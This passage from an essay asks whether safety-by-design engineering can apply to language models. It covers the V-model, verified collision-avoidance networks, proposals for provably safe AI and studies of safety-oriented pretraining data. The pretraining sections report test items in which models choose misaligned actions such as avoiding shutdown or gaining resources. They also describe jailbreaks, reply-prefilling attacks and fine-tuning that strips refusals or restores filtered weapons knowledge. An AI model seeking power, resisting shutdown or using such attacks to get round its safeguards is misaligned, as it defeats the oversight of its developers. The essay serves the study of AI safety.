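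Worden also says that a tractable theory is "literally not possible", rather than just beyond today's engineers. Some small networks are counterexamples. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and his colleagues trained one to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock. They worked out that it had learned to convert the numbers to angles and combine them with trigonometry. Its weights would have looked like an unstructured catalogue on their own, but a short theory explained what they did. Nobody has come close to explaining a whole language model this way. Nanda's team also found the method after training, so their theory explained an existing network rather than guiding its design.

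### Where a trained network drops out of the V-model

Engineers often draw the development of a safety-critical system as a letter V. Going down the left side, they state what the whole system must do, divide that into requirements for its parts, and write a specification for each part. They build the parts at the bottom. Going up the right side, they test each part against its specification, then join the parts into larger and larger pieces, testing each piece against the matching document from the left side, until they test the whole system against the requirements they started with.

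The table follows this V-model for an imaginary train's brakes and for a language model.

| Step | Train brakes | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State what the whole system must do | The train must stop before a red signal | Developers can write rules, often with vague words such as "harmful" |
| Divide this among the parts | The controller must order full braking within half a second | No known part of the network has the job of refusing dangerous requests |
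| Specify and build each part | Programmers write code to the controller's specification | Training adjusts all the weights together |
| Test each part | Engineers feed the controller simulated signals | No layer has a specification to test it against |
| Join the parts and test again | Engineers connect the controller to the brakes | The network never had separate parts to join |
| Test the whole system | The train makes trial runs | Testers try a sample of conversations |

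Only the first and last of these steps apply to the network, which makes its faults harder to trace as well as to prevent. If the train overruns a signal on a trial run, engineers can use the results of all the smaller tests to find out why. If a language model gives somebody instructions for a poison, its developers have very little to work from besides a failed test of the whole system.

The V-model can still work for the product around the network. A company can specify and test the program that decides which files a model may open or which payments it may make. Worden recommends something like this, even though he states the objection in an extreme form. He would enclose the network in an outer system that can block any of the network's proposed actions, so that engineers could show that the whole system is safe whatever the network does. But the outer system would have to detect harm,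 and he points out that this would require a model of human society as well as of physics, because many of the harms that AI can do are social.

Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed the V-model in a keynote to software engineers in July 2026. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) says that traditional software has a formal foundation, while language models have a statistical one that cannot support the hard assurances safety engineers need. She cites Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who argues that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous.

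Probability can't be the whole problem, though, because traditional safety cases already include probabilistic models of risk, as Lee and colleagues observe. Engineers can cope with a valve that sticks once in ten thousand uses because they know which valve it is and what happens when it sticks. Shaw also says engineers are used to uncertainty from physical hardware or varying inputs, but that the uncertainty in a language model is of a different kind. Judging by the table, the more serious problem seems to be losing the link between a requirement and an identifiable part that has to meet it.

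In the ordinary V-model, suppliers can work separately because each has a precise specification. But Lee and colleagues note that the owner of a proprietary language model may update it without telling the companies that build products on it, so a company cannot be sure that the version it tested is the one its customers are using.

A blueprint doesn't guarantee safety either. Shaw retells Leveson's example of a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. The computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after it had opened a valve to add more catalyst. The engineers who wrote the requirement had meant that the temperature and pressure should stay the same, but the programmers had taken "controlled variables" to mean settings in the software, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. The engineers and programmers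 had every step of the V available to them, and they still misunderstood each other at the requirements stage.

Complete specifications are rare in ordinary software, according to Shaw. Engineers usually work until the result is good enough for its purpose, and she wants them to do this openly. She would have them keep a list of what they know about a program, with the source of each item and how much confidence it deserves, instead of a specification that claims to be complete. An entry might record, with high confidence, that a program responded in 8 milliseconds, give or take 2, in a benchmark test. Engineers should require more confidence when a failure would do more harm or when a human is less likely to be watching. Developers could keep such a list for a language model too, so its lack of a blueprint looks more like a difference of degree, at least compared with office software. Shaw's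 view of adding safety late is mixed, since she says that security must be part of a system from the start but also that finding and fixing a problem sometimes costs less than preventing it.

Aviation regulators have so far extended the V-model rather than abandoned it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed a W-shaped process, with extra steps for training a network and verifying how it learned. Among other things, the agency asks developers for a numerical bound on how well the network will perform on inputs outside its training data, but it concedes that the bounds statisticians can prove for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional aviation processes for a few applications, such as reading runway signs, up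 to the middle of the five levels of criticality. Above that level, the standard methods are not enough.

### A network that engineers can check completely

The same researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, describe a case in which a neural network nobody designed in detail can still meet a very strict requirement. The case is based on ACAS X, a new system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. Its designers describe encounters between two aircraft mathematically and calculate the best advice for each situation in advance, which produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB (about 4.3 gigabytes) of memory, while the latest versions of one General Electric flight computer have about half a gigabyte.

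A neural network can learn to reproduce most of the table in far less space, but it will get some entries wrong, and a pilot following a wrong entry might turn towards the other aircraft. So Christensen and colleagues run the trained network on every input in the original table and, wherever it is wrong, store the correct answer in a small lookup table. In flight, the program would check the small table first and use the network only if it found nothing there. They call the combination a Safety Net.

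They built two collision avoidance systems, using simplified open-source versions of ACAS X. The horizontal one tells pilots to turn, and the vertical one tells them to climb or descend.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Inputs in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Average share of inputs the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
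| Total size, with lookup tables | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The lookup tables hold roughly 7,500 corrections for the horizontal system and 810,000 for the vertical one. Both systems would fit in the flight computer. On an ordinary workstation processor, each answers in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the advice only has to change about once a second.

Nobody wrote the weights of these networks, and the method does not require anyone to understand them. A badly trained network would only need a bigger lookup table of corrections. The designers can therefore promise, before training starts, that the finished system will agree with the original table at every input. That guarantee refutes the claim that safety by design is impossible without a blueprint of the weights. The researchers call the method safety by design, but it is also patching, because the corrections come after training.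 The patching is reliable because the designers arranged in advance to have a complete list of the faults.

The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and the program rounds any real situation to the nearest of them. The horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 for each of their networks, so they present their result as a demonstration of the method. "Correct" means only that the answer matches the original table, so the Safety Net will reproduce any mistake the designers made in calculating that table.

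A language model has far too many possible inputs for such a check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of only ten tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but real prompts are often thousands of tokens long. Rounding doesn't help either. Rounding an altitude to the nearest value in a table usually makes little difference to the best advice, but adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse it.

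Even unlimited computing power would not be enough to check a language model fully, because there is no complete table of right answers to check it against. The collision networks only compress answers that engineers already have, and their developers test them on the examples used for training, which would be cheating in most machine learning. People use language models for answers that nobody has written down. Whether an answer is acceptable may also depend on who is asking and why, since a question about poisons could come from a nurse or a murderer. Lee and colleagues say that evaluators often have to resort to comparisons, such as checking that the system does no worse than the people or programs it replaces. Those people or programs may never have passed a formal safety test.

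Some tasks, such as proving theorems, lie in between. Mathematicians have no table of all proofs, but a computer can check each step of a proof, so Russell's formal oracle could meet a strict standard without such a table.

### Building a different kind of system

Russell accepts the objection's premise. *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"* (Chambers, 2024), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes him as saying that he does not know how to stop today's systems from misbehaving. He wants developers to build something else, as in his parable of the birds.

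Russell calls the alternative provably beneficial AI. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises this as AI whose actions people can bound and control with mathematical guarantees. In his talk to AI safety researchers, Russell said the only other way to keep humans in control is the one in the novel *Dune*, where people do without computers.

Russell also co-wrote a position paper with Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) that describes what they call guaranteed safe AI. Such a system would have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The collision system is a small version of this, with a mathematical description of two aircraft, a table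 of correct advice, and a program that checks every entry. The goal is to do the same for much more general systems, which would require a world model good enough to predict what happens when an AI sends an email or gives medical advice.

Defenders of current practice can reply that an alternative can't guide anyone until it exists, and that companies won't adopt it until it is competitive. Safety Nets do well on both counts in their small field, because engineers can build them today and they use less memory than the table they replace. Guaranteed safe AI was a research programme when Dalrymple and colleagues proposed it, and nobody has since used it to build a general-purpose rival to language models. If a safer system turned out to be much less capable, a careful developer who switched to it might lose customers to less careful ones. The world would then be no safer, and the careful developer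 would have less influence.

This reply is a good objection to Russell's proposal as advice about what to build next year, but a weaker one to the proposal as a rule about what to permit. A regulator can refuse to certify an aeroplane without first designing a better one. Whether a safer technology is competitive also depends partly on the law, which can ban the sale of less safe rivals. This answer depends on enough governments enforcing such a rule, including governments that fear falling behind. That is a large political assumption, but the lack of a ready alternative doesn't refute it.

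### Working on motivations before the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, has made a different reply in an open argument with Dileep George, an AI and neuroscience researcher who joined Google DeepMind in 2022. Both expect that language models will not lead to the most powerful AI. George compares them to airships, a successful technology that aeroplanes soon overtook. Both suspect that the technology that replaces language models will use something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, and George wants to find out how that algorithm works. He has said that if AI causes problems during development, people will notice and adapt.

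Byrnes wants researchers to work out how to give such an AI good motivations before they fill in the details of how it learns. He argues that designers would have to choose what the system finds rewarding, though he does not ask them to write down what it will know, which would be as hopeless as it is for a language model. He compares this to the brain, where in his view evolution built drives such as hunger and the wish for company mainly into the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex learns about the world. He says that if the designers of MuZero, a game-playing program, had set its reward permanently to zero, it would have made random moves forever and would not have developed kindness by itself.

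So even a system that learns nearly everything has one part that people write, and Byrnes thinks research on that part should come first. He expects work on the cortex to be almost no help with it. He also doubts there would be time to catch up later, because few people pay attention to a new learning algorithm until it works better than what they already have. By then, he thinks, it might be only a couple of years from being dangerous, or already dangerous.

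Designers might not be able to plan a system's motivations before anyone knows how it will learn. Byrnes thinks scientists already know enough about the brain to make progress, but he says nobody has a solution yet. He proposes an order for doing the research. His argument also depends on a forecast about language models that he holds without much confidence, and it only partly applies to those models. Developers choose the objective in pretraining and the rewards in later training, but that is not the same as choosing what the system ends up wanting.

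### The missing theory as the danger

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has pressed that last point. He expects a trained AI to care about odd things that happened to go along with reward during training, much as natural selection favoured people who left descendants and produced people who like ice cream. (Critics object that evolution is a poor model of how a network trains, and the dispute is still going on.)

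In a 2023 essay, Soares complained that AI had once been a science whose practitioners tried to understand minds, and had become the business of training enormous networks without understanding them. He therefore agrees that there is no blueprint, and considers this the main problem. If a developer argued that aerospace rules do not apply because nobody understands the system, he would presumably answer that this is a reason not to build it.

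He describes fairly concretely how researchers could show understanding. They could write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks can do now, or predict strange failures before anyone comes across them. These tests are useful because a person could fail them. Nanda's work on the small network that adds is a step towards passing the first.

Soares does not think a blueprint alone would solve the problem. Researchers who understood a network well enough to direct it would also see how to make it more capable, and he expects the gains in capability to come first. This is a problem for anyone who wants developers to work out the theory before they build, because publishing the theory might speed up the building. He concluded that the world should stop and look for a way forward that avoids building such systems.

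Several readers thought Soares was asking for too much. One replied that developers might find ways to make a network behave well in new situations without understanding it well enough to rewrite it by hand. Engineering history gives this some support, since the doctor pump prevented boiler explosions that steamboat crews could not explain. But the crews did know to watch for low water. Soares would say that nobody knows what to watch for in a mind that might one day be cleverer than its makers, and so far he is right.

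### What a broken comparison proves

Even if a trained network is so unlike a reactor that the history of reactors is irrelevant to it, we can't conclude that post-hoc safety will work. That would be denying the antecedent. The premises "if AI is like a reactor, late safety will fail" and "AI is not like a reactor" leave open whether late safety will fail, because it could fail for reasons that don't depend on the analogy.

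People sometimes use the objection to argue that the comparison with reactors is too weak to settle anything, and the missing blueprint gives that argument considerable support. They also use it to make the stronger claim that, since developers can't design AI to be safe in advance, they may as well build it and align it afterwards. That claim needs evidence about post-hoc methods, which the objection doesn't provide.

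The lack of a blueprint may count against adding safety after training. Where late repairs worked in the past, engineers could find the cause of a failure and check that they had removed it. Both are harder without a blueprint. A developer who trains a model to stop giving out recipes for poison can see that it now refuses the requests in the test, but has no drawing that shows whether the old behaviour is gone or would return if somebody worded the request differently. This concern does not depend on any resemblance between models and reactors, because it follows from the same missing blueprint that people cite to reject the comparison.

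Other differences help with repair. For example, engineers can easily copy a model and restore earlier versions. Experiments are needed to determine how far these advantages make up for the missing blueprint.

Developers have some control over a model even without a blueprint, which people who raise the objection also tend to overlook. They can decide what the model may do without human approval, and they choose its training data. The data is most directly connected to what the model learns, and researchers have begun to test how much they can improve safety by changing the data before pretraining starts.

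## How far safety can be set by training data before a model is finished

Developers choose a model's pretraining text before the model can do anything, so if a learned system has a design stage, the choice of text is probably part of it. To measure the effect of that choice, researchers train several models that differ only in their pretraining text, give them the same later training and compare how they behave. Each comparison requires training another model from scratch, which is expensive, so the main experiments have used models of at most about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), far smaller than the ones leading companies sell.

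### Removing dangerous knowledge

The simplest way to handle dangerous text in training data is to delete it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* as a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A developer can train such a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but a user can undo that training, usually within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

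The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For the models trained on filtered data, a program deleted every document that contained two or more terms from a list connected with dangerous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. The researchers trained the comparison models on the unfiltered text, then applied "circuit breaking" to some of them, a post-training method that scrambles a network's internal activity on chosen topics. They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They first removed questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%.

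The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, where the model could not compare the answers side by side. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the biology knowledge they lacked.

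Precise facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that never read them has nothing for an attacker to uncover, whereas post-training tends to hide knowledge that is still there. But filtered models can still use facts they are given, and they did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers also concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred can run more. They think an attacker would find it harder to collect good training text than to run more steps.

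Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

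The figure of 7,000 needs some caution because it seems to rest on extending a fitted line beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained. They increased the data in step with model size, so their largest model used roughly 900 times the computing power of their smallest. The figure also measures only a delay in learning, since a filter always misses something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages.

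A model can also infer a forbidden fact from permitted ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an invented world of drugs and their effects, with models of 135 million parameters trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. The training data included sentences such as "drug B leads to heart failure", because patients need to know about side effects. The reverse sentences, from heart failure to a drug that causes it, were deleted because a poisoner would want those. The models still learned from harmless examples how to reverse such statements. Post-training taught them to refuse a poisoner's questions, but they answered 31% of these questions when the attacker supplied the first word of the reply, and 43% after harmless further training. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to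 54%.

Removing text may also reduce a model's general ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained for long enough benefit even from text that developers usually discard as poor. That work is about quality rather than danger, and removing one narrow topic probably has little effect on general ability. A company running short of text will be less willing to remove a broad topic.

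O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for knowledge but not for tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A tendency doesn't depend on a few documents, and earlier experiments found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning how to build a weapon but would do little to make it honest.

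### Changing what a model reads about AI

The internet contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. When a user tells a language model that it is an AI assistant, the model may predict what such a character would do and behave accordingly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

One study tested how training data affects a model's safety by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining. The first model's data was unfiltered, and the second's had most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved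 badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without them |
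|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered data contained hardly any examples of an AI making a high-stakes decision, whereas the good examples often showed an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it.

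Random guessing would give 50% on these questions, so the unfiltered model looks more like one without a settled preference than one that seeks power. The training was also close to the test, because for each question in the middle column the team generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and behaved well. The right-hand column is better evidence because the team generated no documents for those questions, although Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from the same sort of AI safety writing.

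All four models then received the same post-training on conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AI picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. It lost about four percentage points on average across seven tests of ability. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI was also less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered model. The stories may have given it a clearer representation of bad behaviour, which made that behaviour easier to train away.

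The extra documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The team trained each version only once and left out reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is now a large part of how leading companies train their models.

### When safety has to enter the training

Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. When the examples appeared only in an extra billion tokens after midtraining, the post-trained model picked the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they were included throughout. This suggests that a developer could correct an existing base model with fairly little extra training, which is closer to post-hoc safety than to design.

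Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested the proposal by Aydin and colleagues to build values in from the first token, and three people worked on both papers. They used a language model to write first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, responding to each document in light of a constitution, which is a written list of values and rules. The comments averaged 53 tokens. About half of the annotated text was harmful, and the rest was a random sample of harmless text.

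The larger models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. There were five versions: one with no comments, one that did not learn from harmful documents, one with comments throughout, one with the same comments only in midtraining, and one with both. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations.

The models with comments from the start followed the constitution best. They also did better on moral dilemmas that training had not targeted, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The version with comments throughout chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the version with late comments. The late version did no better than the model without comments. The versions with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favoured learning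 and creativity. Changing the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60% had little effect on these results.

Late comments, however, worked at least as well as early ones at making models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Adding safety examples to post-training made jailbreaks much less successful, though increasing these examples beyond 5% of the mixture added little benefit. So in these models the values came mainly from pretraining, while refusal depended heavily on later training.

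The researchers think that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, that post-training selects one to be the assistant, and that their early comments supply a suitable one. In an experiment that supports this well, they removed from post-training every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that called for that article. Across five articles, the model with early comments cited the missing article on average 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the model without comments never cited it.

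Most of the early comments' advantage on the dilemmas disappeared if the researchers used ordinary answers in post-training instead of answers in the style of the comments. Further training on 60,000 examples from a chemistry course raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and the early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples prevented the increase.

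The two papers' results on timing may differ because they used different tests. Tice and colleagues wrote documents about the kinds of situation in their test questions, and adding such documents late in training may be enough to teach a model about those situations. The dilemmas in the later paper were less similar to anything in its training text. This is a guess, and checking it would require trying both kinds of text on the same model with the same questions. Scale may matter as well, since adding comments early gave an advantage of only about 4 points on the dilemmas, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

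In a third study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the interventions began and found that the best starting time depends on how people run the finished model. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until the interventions began at 0%, 20% or 60% of training. They then added harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some runs, a tag that marked harmful passages. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

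They measured how often each model went along with harmful requests. With ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, the safest models were those whose safety material began after 20% or 60% of training. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of all with this method. With SafeBeam, which develops several continuations at once and discards those the model rates most likely to lead to the harmful tag, starting the safety material at the beginning of training was generally best. However, a later start was better even with SafeBeam against jailbreaks found by automatically searching for effective strings of text.

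Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn from safety material, while SafeBeam benefits when the model has a long time to learn what the tag means. A model that starts on safety material earlier also sees more of it in total, so timing and quantity changed together, although more material did not consistently make a model safer. If the result holds for larger models, developers would need to know how people will run a model before choosing how to train it, but developers of open-weight models don't control how people run them.

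### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li and colleagues found that no amount of deletion produced a model that was both safe and useful in the invented world of drugs, so they tried to teach models to notice harmful text as they produce it. Their program splits each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words, inserts a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each one, and ends the text after an unsafe label. A model trained on these documents should learn to judge its own output every few sentences and stop when it judges the output unsafe. After this training, the two attacks succeeded 8% and 2% of the time in the invented world, and the model answered 75% of harmless questions correctly.

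A repeat of the experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of real text. A model trained on the verdicts only in post-training recognised 80% of unsafe answers, while one trained on them from the start recognised 91%, with slightly more false alarms. When fine-tuned on harmful examples, the model with early verdicts also continued checking for longer.

After that attack, the model went along with only 7% of harmful requests, compared with over 75% for an ordinary model. But this protection depended partly on two safeguards that the attacker could not reach while the company controlled the model. The company would mix about 30 of its own examples into whatever the attacker supplied, and would prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. When the researchers removed both safeguards, as anyone who downloaded the model could, the figure rose to 79.5%.

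### Shifting the odds and excluding a behaviour

A structural safeguard in engineering can make a failure impossible as long as stated conditions hold. For example, if the compiler is sound, an attacker can never find a memory-safety error in Rust code that has nothing marked `unsafe`. The pretraining methods only make a behaviour less likely.

The difference matters most for long tasks. If a model makes *n* independent choices and chooses badly with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one bad choice is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 9%, the best post-trained result in *Alignment Pretraining*, twenty choices give an 85% chance of at least one bad one. With *p* at 1%, the chance is still 18%. If the design excludes the bad choice, the chance is zero however many choices the model makes. The calculation is only an illustration, because real choices are rarely as loaded as those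 test questions and are not independent. But an agent working for hours with tools may make hundreds of decisions, and an attacker can keep trying.

None of these experiments tested such an agent. Tice and colleagues say their models were not capable of that kind of work. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two options in a dilemma, because models of that size often hedged or refused when answering freely. A search tool would also weaken the protection from filtering, because an agent could look up the information that was filtered out.

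It is also unclear what happens with much larger models. The advantages of early comments and of token filtering grew with scale. But Li and colleagues, who tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, found that those given verdicts only in post-training got better at recognising unsafe text quickly as they grew, so the benefit of starting early may shrink. Minder and colleagues also note that some companies now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and they do not know whether the values they instilled would survive that much reinforcement learning.

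Engineering safeguards also fail, but an engineer can usually calculate the probability of failure beforehand from the plant's structure and the known failure rates of its parts. Nobody could have calculated the 9% figure before training the model and asking it the questions.

### Whether these choices count as design

These results give considerable support to people who think the engineering rule applies to AI. Some choices that developers made before the model existed achieved things that later corrections in the same experiments did not. Safety by design includes limiting a danger as well as excluding it. The spare fuel channels at the Hanford reactor, for example, did not exclude a danger, but they made it possible to fix a problem that nobody had foreseen. Tice and colleagues hope that better pretraining will likewise give post-training a better starting point. On this reading, the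 lack of a blueprint is a poor reason to leave safety until the end, because developers can work on the training text from the beginning.

A sceptic can reply that the researchers changed some text, trained a model and tested it to see the result. Several results surprised them. Safe text alone produced the least safe base model, and extra stories about bad AI led to a better model after post-training. O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching their filtered models false biology would help, but it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. An engineer who understood the system would not be surprised so often. Better training data is like a better diet for the birds in Russell's parable, in that the regulator still has to watch how the result behaves.

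The supporters of the engineering rule have the stronger case on dangerous knowledge. There the researchers had a reason in advance to expect the method to work, and they can list the ways round it: text supplied by a user, scraps that the filter missed, and deductions from permitted facts. On values the sceptic is closer to the truth at present. Aydin and colleagues had hoped for models that "couldn't even function without adhering to their baked-in values". When Minder and colleagues disabled the part of their models' internal activity that produces refusals, the models became easy to jailbreak and their general abilities were unaffected. The models with early comments kept their lead on values, but they plainly could function without much of their training in safety. (Aydin and colleagues had allowed that their approach might turn out to be only one more layer of protection.)

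If values have to be trained in from the first token, they will be expensive to change later, which is also the main drawback of early decisions in engineering. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, and a leading company's model takes far more. A developer who found a mistake in the constitution after pretraining would have to start again or try to correct the finished model. If late additions work as well as Tice and colleagues found, the developer could go back to a saved copy and repeat only the last tenth of the training.

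## The objection that a model's properties are known only after training

The researchers who tried to make models safer by changing their pretraining text had to train and test each model to see whether the change had worked. Critics of the engineering comparison think AI development always goes this way. An aircraft designer can calculate how much load a wing will bear before anyone builds it, but the critics argue that developers find out what a model can do only once it exists, so they cannot design out its dangers beforehand.

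People who raise this objection may mean that nobody can predict anything about a model before training, but the evidence goes against this. They may mean that developers can predict its average performance but not whether it will do a particular thing, such as lie to users or help with a cyberattack. The evidence largely supports this claim. Or they may mean that a model's safety stays uncertain even after it is finished and tested. The evidence supports this too, but it is a problem for anyone who uses the objection to defend building first, because building and testing the model would not settle whether it is safe.

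*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) comes close to the most sweeping version of this objection. Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues that a generally intelligent agent would find its own ways to exploit a complicated world, so its potential behaviour is "unknowable *a priori*". He thinks people should expect no more of it than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. But unpredictable behaviour can still have reliable limits. A programmer who writes a good chess program can't foresee all its moves but can guarantee that every move will be legal. That guarantee depends on the rules of chess, and nobody has written down anything like them for language models.

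*AI Is Not Software*, an essay from 2024, claims more modestly that a new model, unlike ordinary software, often does things its designers never expected. The contrast is real but partly one of degree. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that mechanical engineers can to some extent choose a part's reliability while designing it, but software designers have very little ability to do this. Engineers were therefore putting software of uncertain reliability into aircraft long before large language models existed.

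### What a scaling law predicts

Developers can predict one property of a model rather well. During pretraining they measure its loss, which is its average error at predicting the next token. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data, usually in this form:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to results from smaller models. *E* is the irreducible error, which remains however good the model is because no one can always predict the next word. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

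Training takes computing power, *C*, roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. If a developer always divides *C* between size and data in the best way, the reducible error, *L* − *E*, is proportional to *C*^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.1, then γ is 0.05, and ten times the computing power cuts the reducible error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the reducible error would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power. These returns are poor, but they are steady enough for a developer to estimate them before paying for a large training run.

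The early estimates disagreed. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant developers had trained several large models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters to count and how carefully people had tuned small models' training settings.

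Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much the tuning matters. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. They still warn that small errors add up when researchers extend a curve beyond their data.

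Scaling laws use small training runs to predict a larger model's loss, so it is false that nobody can predict anything before training. Fermi similarly took measurements on small nuclear piles, but his showed how close he was to danger. Loss is an average over all sorts of text, and it might hardly change while a model learned to write working computer viruses.

### Why steady improvement can look sudden

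Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right. If the steps are independent and its chance of success at each is *p*, its chance of finishing the task is *p*^50.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 97% | 21.8% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

If a tester gave the 90% model a hundred such tasks, it would more likely than not fail them all. The 99% model would finish about 60 of them. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would think a new ability had appeared suddenly, although the model's accuracy on each step had risen from 90% to 99%.

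Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many real cases are like this. That year, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, a definition that *Emergence* (2025) quotes. In their typical case, models below a certain size do no better than chance, and larger ones do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised programming tasks as examples. Dangerous abilities can arrive in the same way if useful ones can.

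Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an artifact of how researchers scored the tests. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is right. When Schaeffer's team used smoother measures, such as the probability a model gave to each correct token, performance improved gradually and predictably.

This explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appeared only once a model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and that the threshold remained when they used smoother measures. They proposed defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size.

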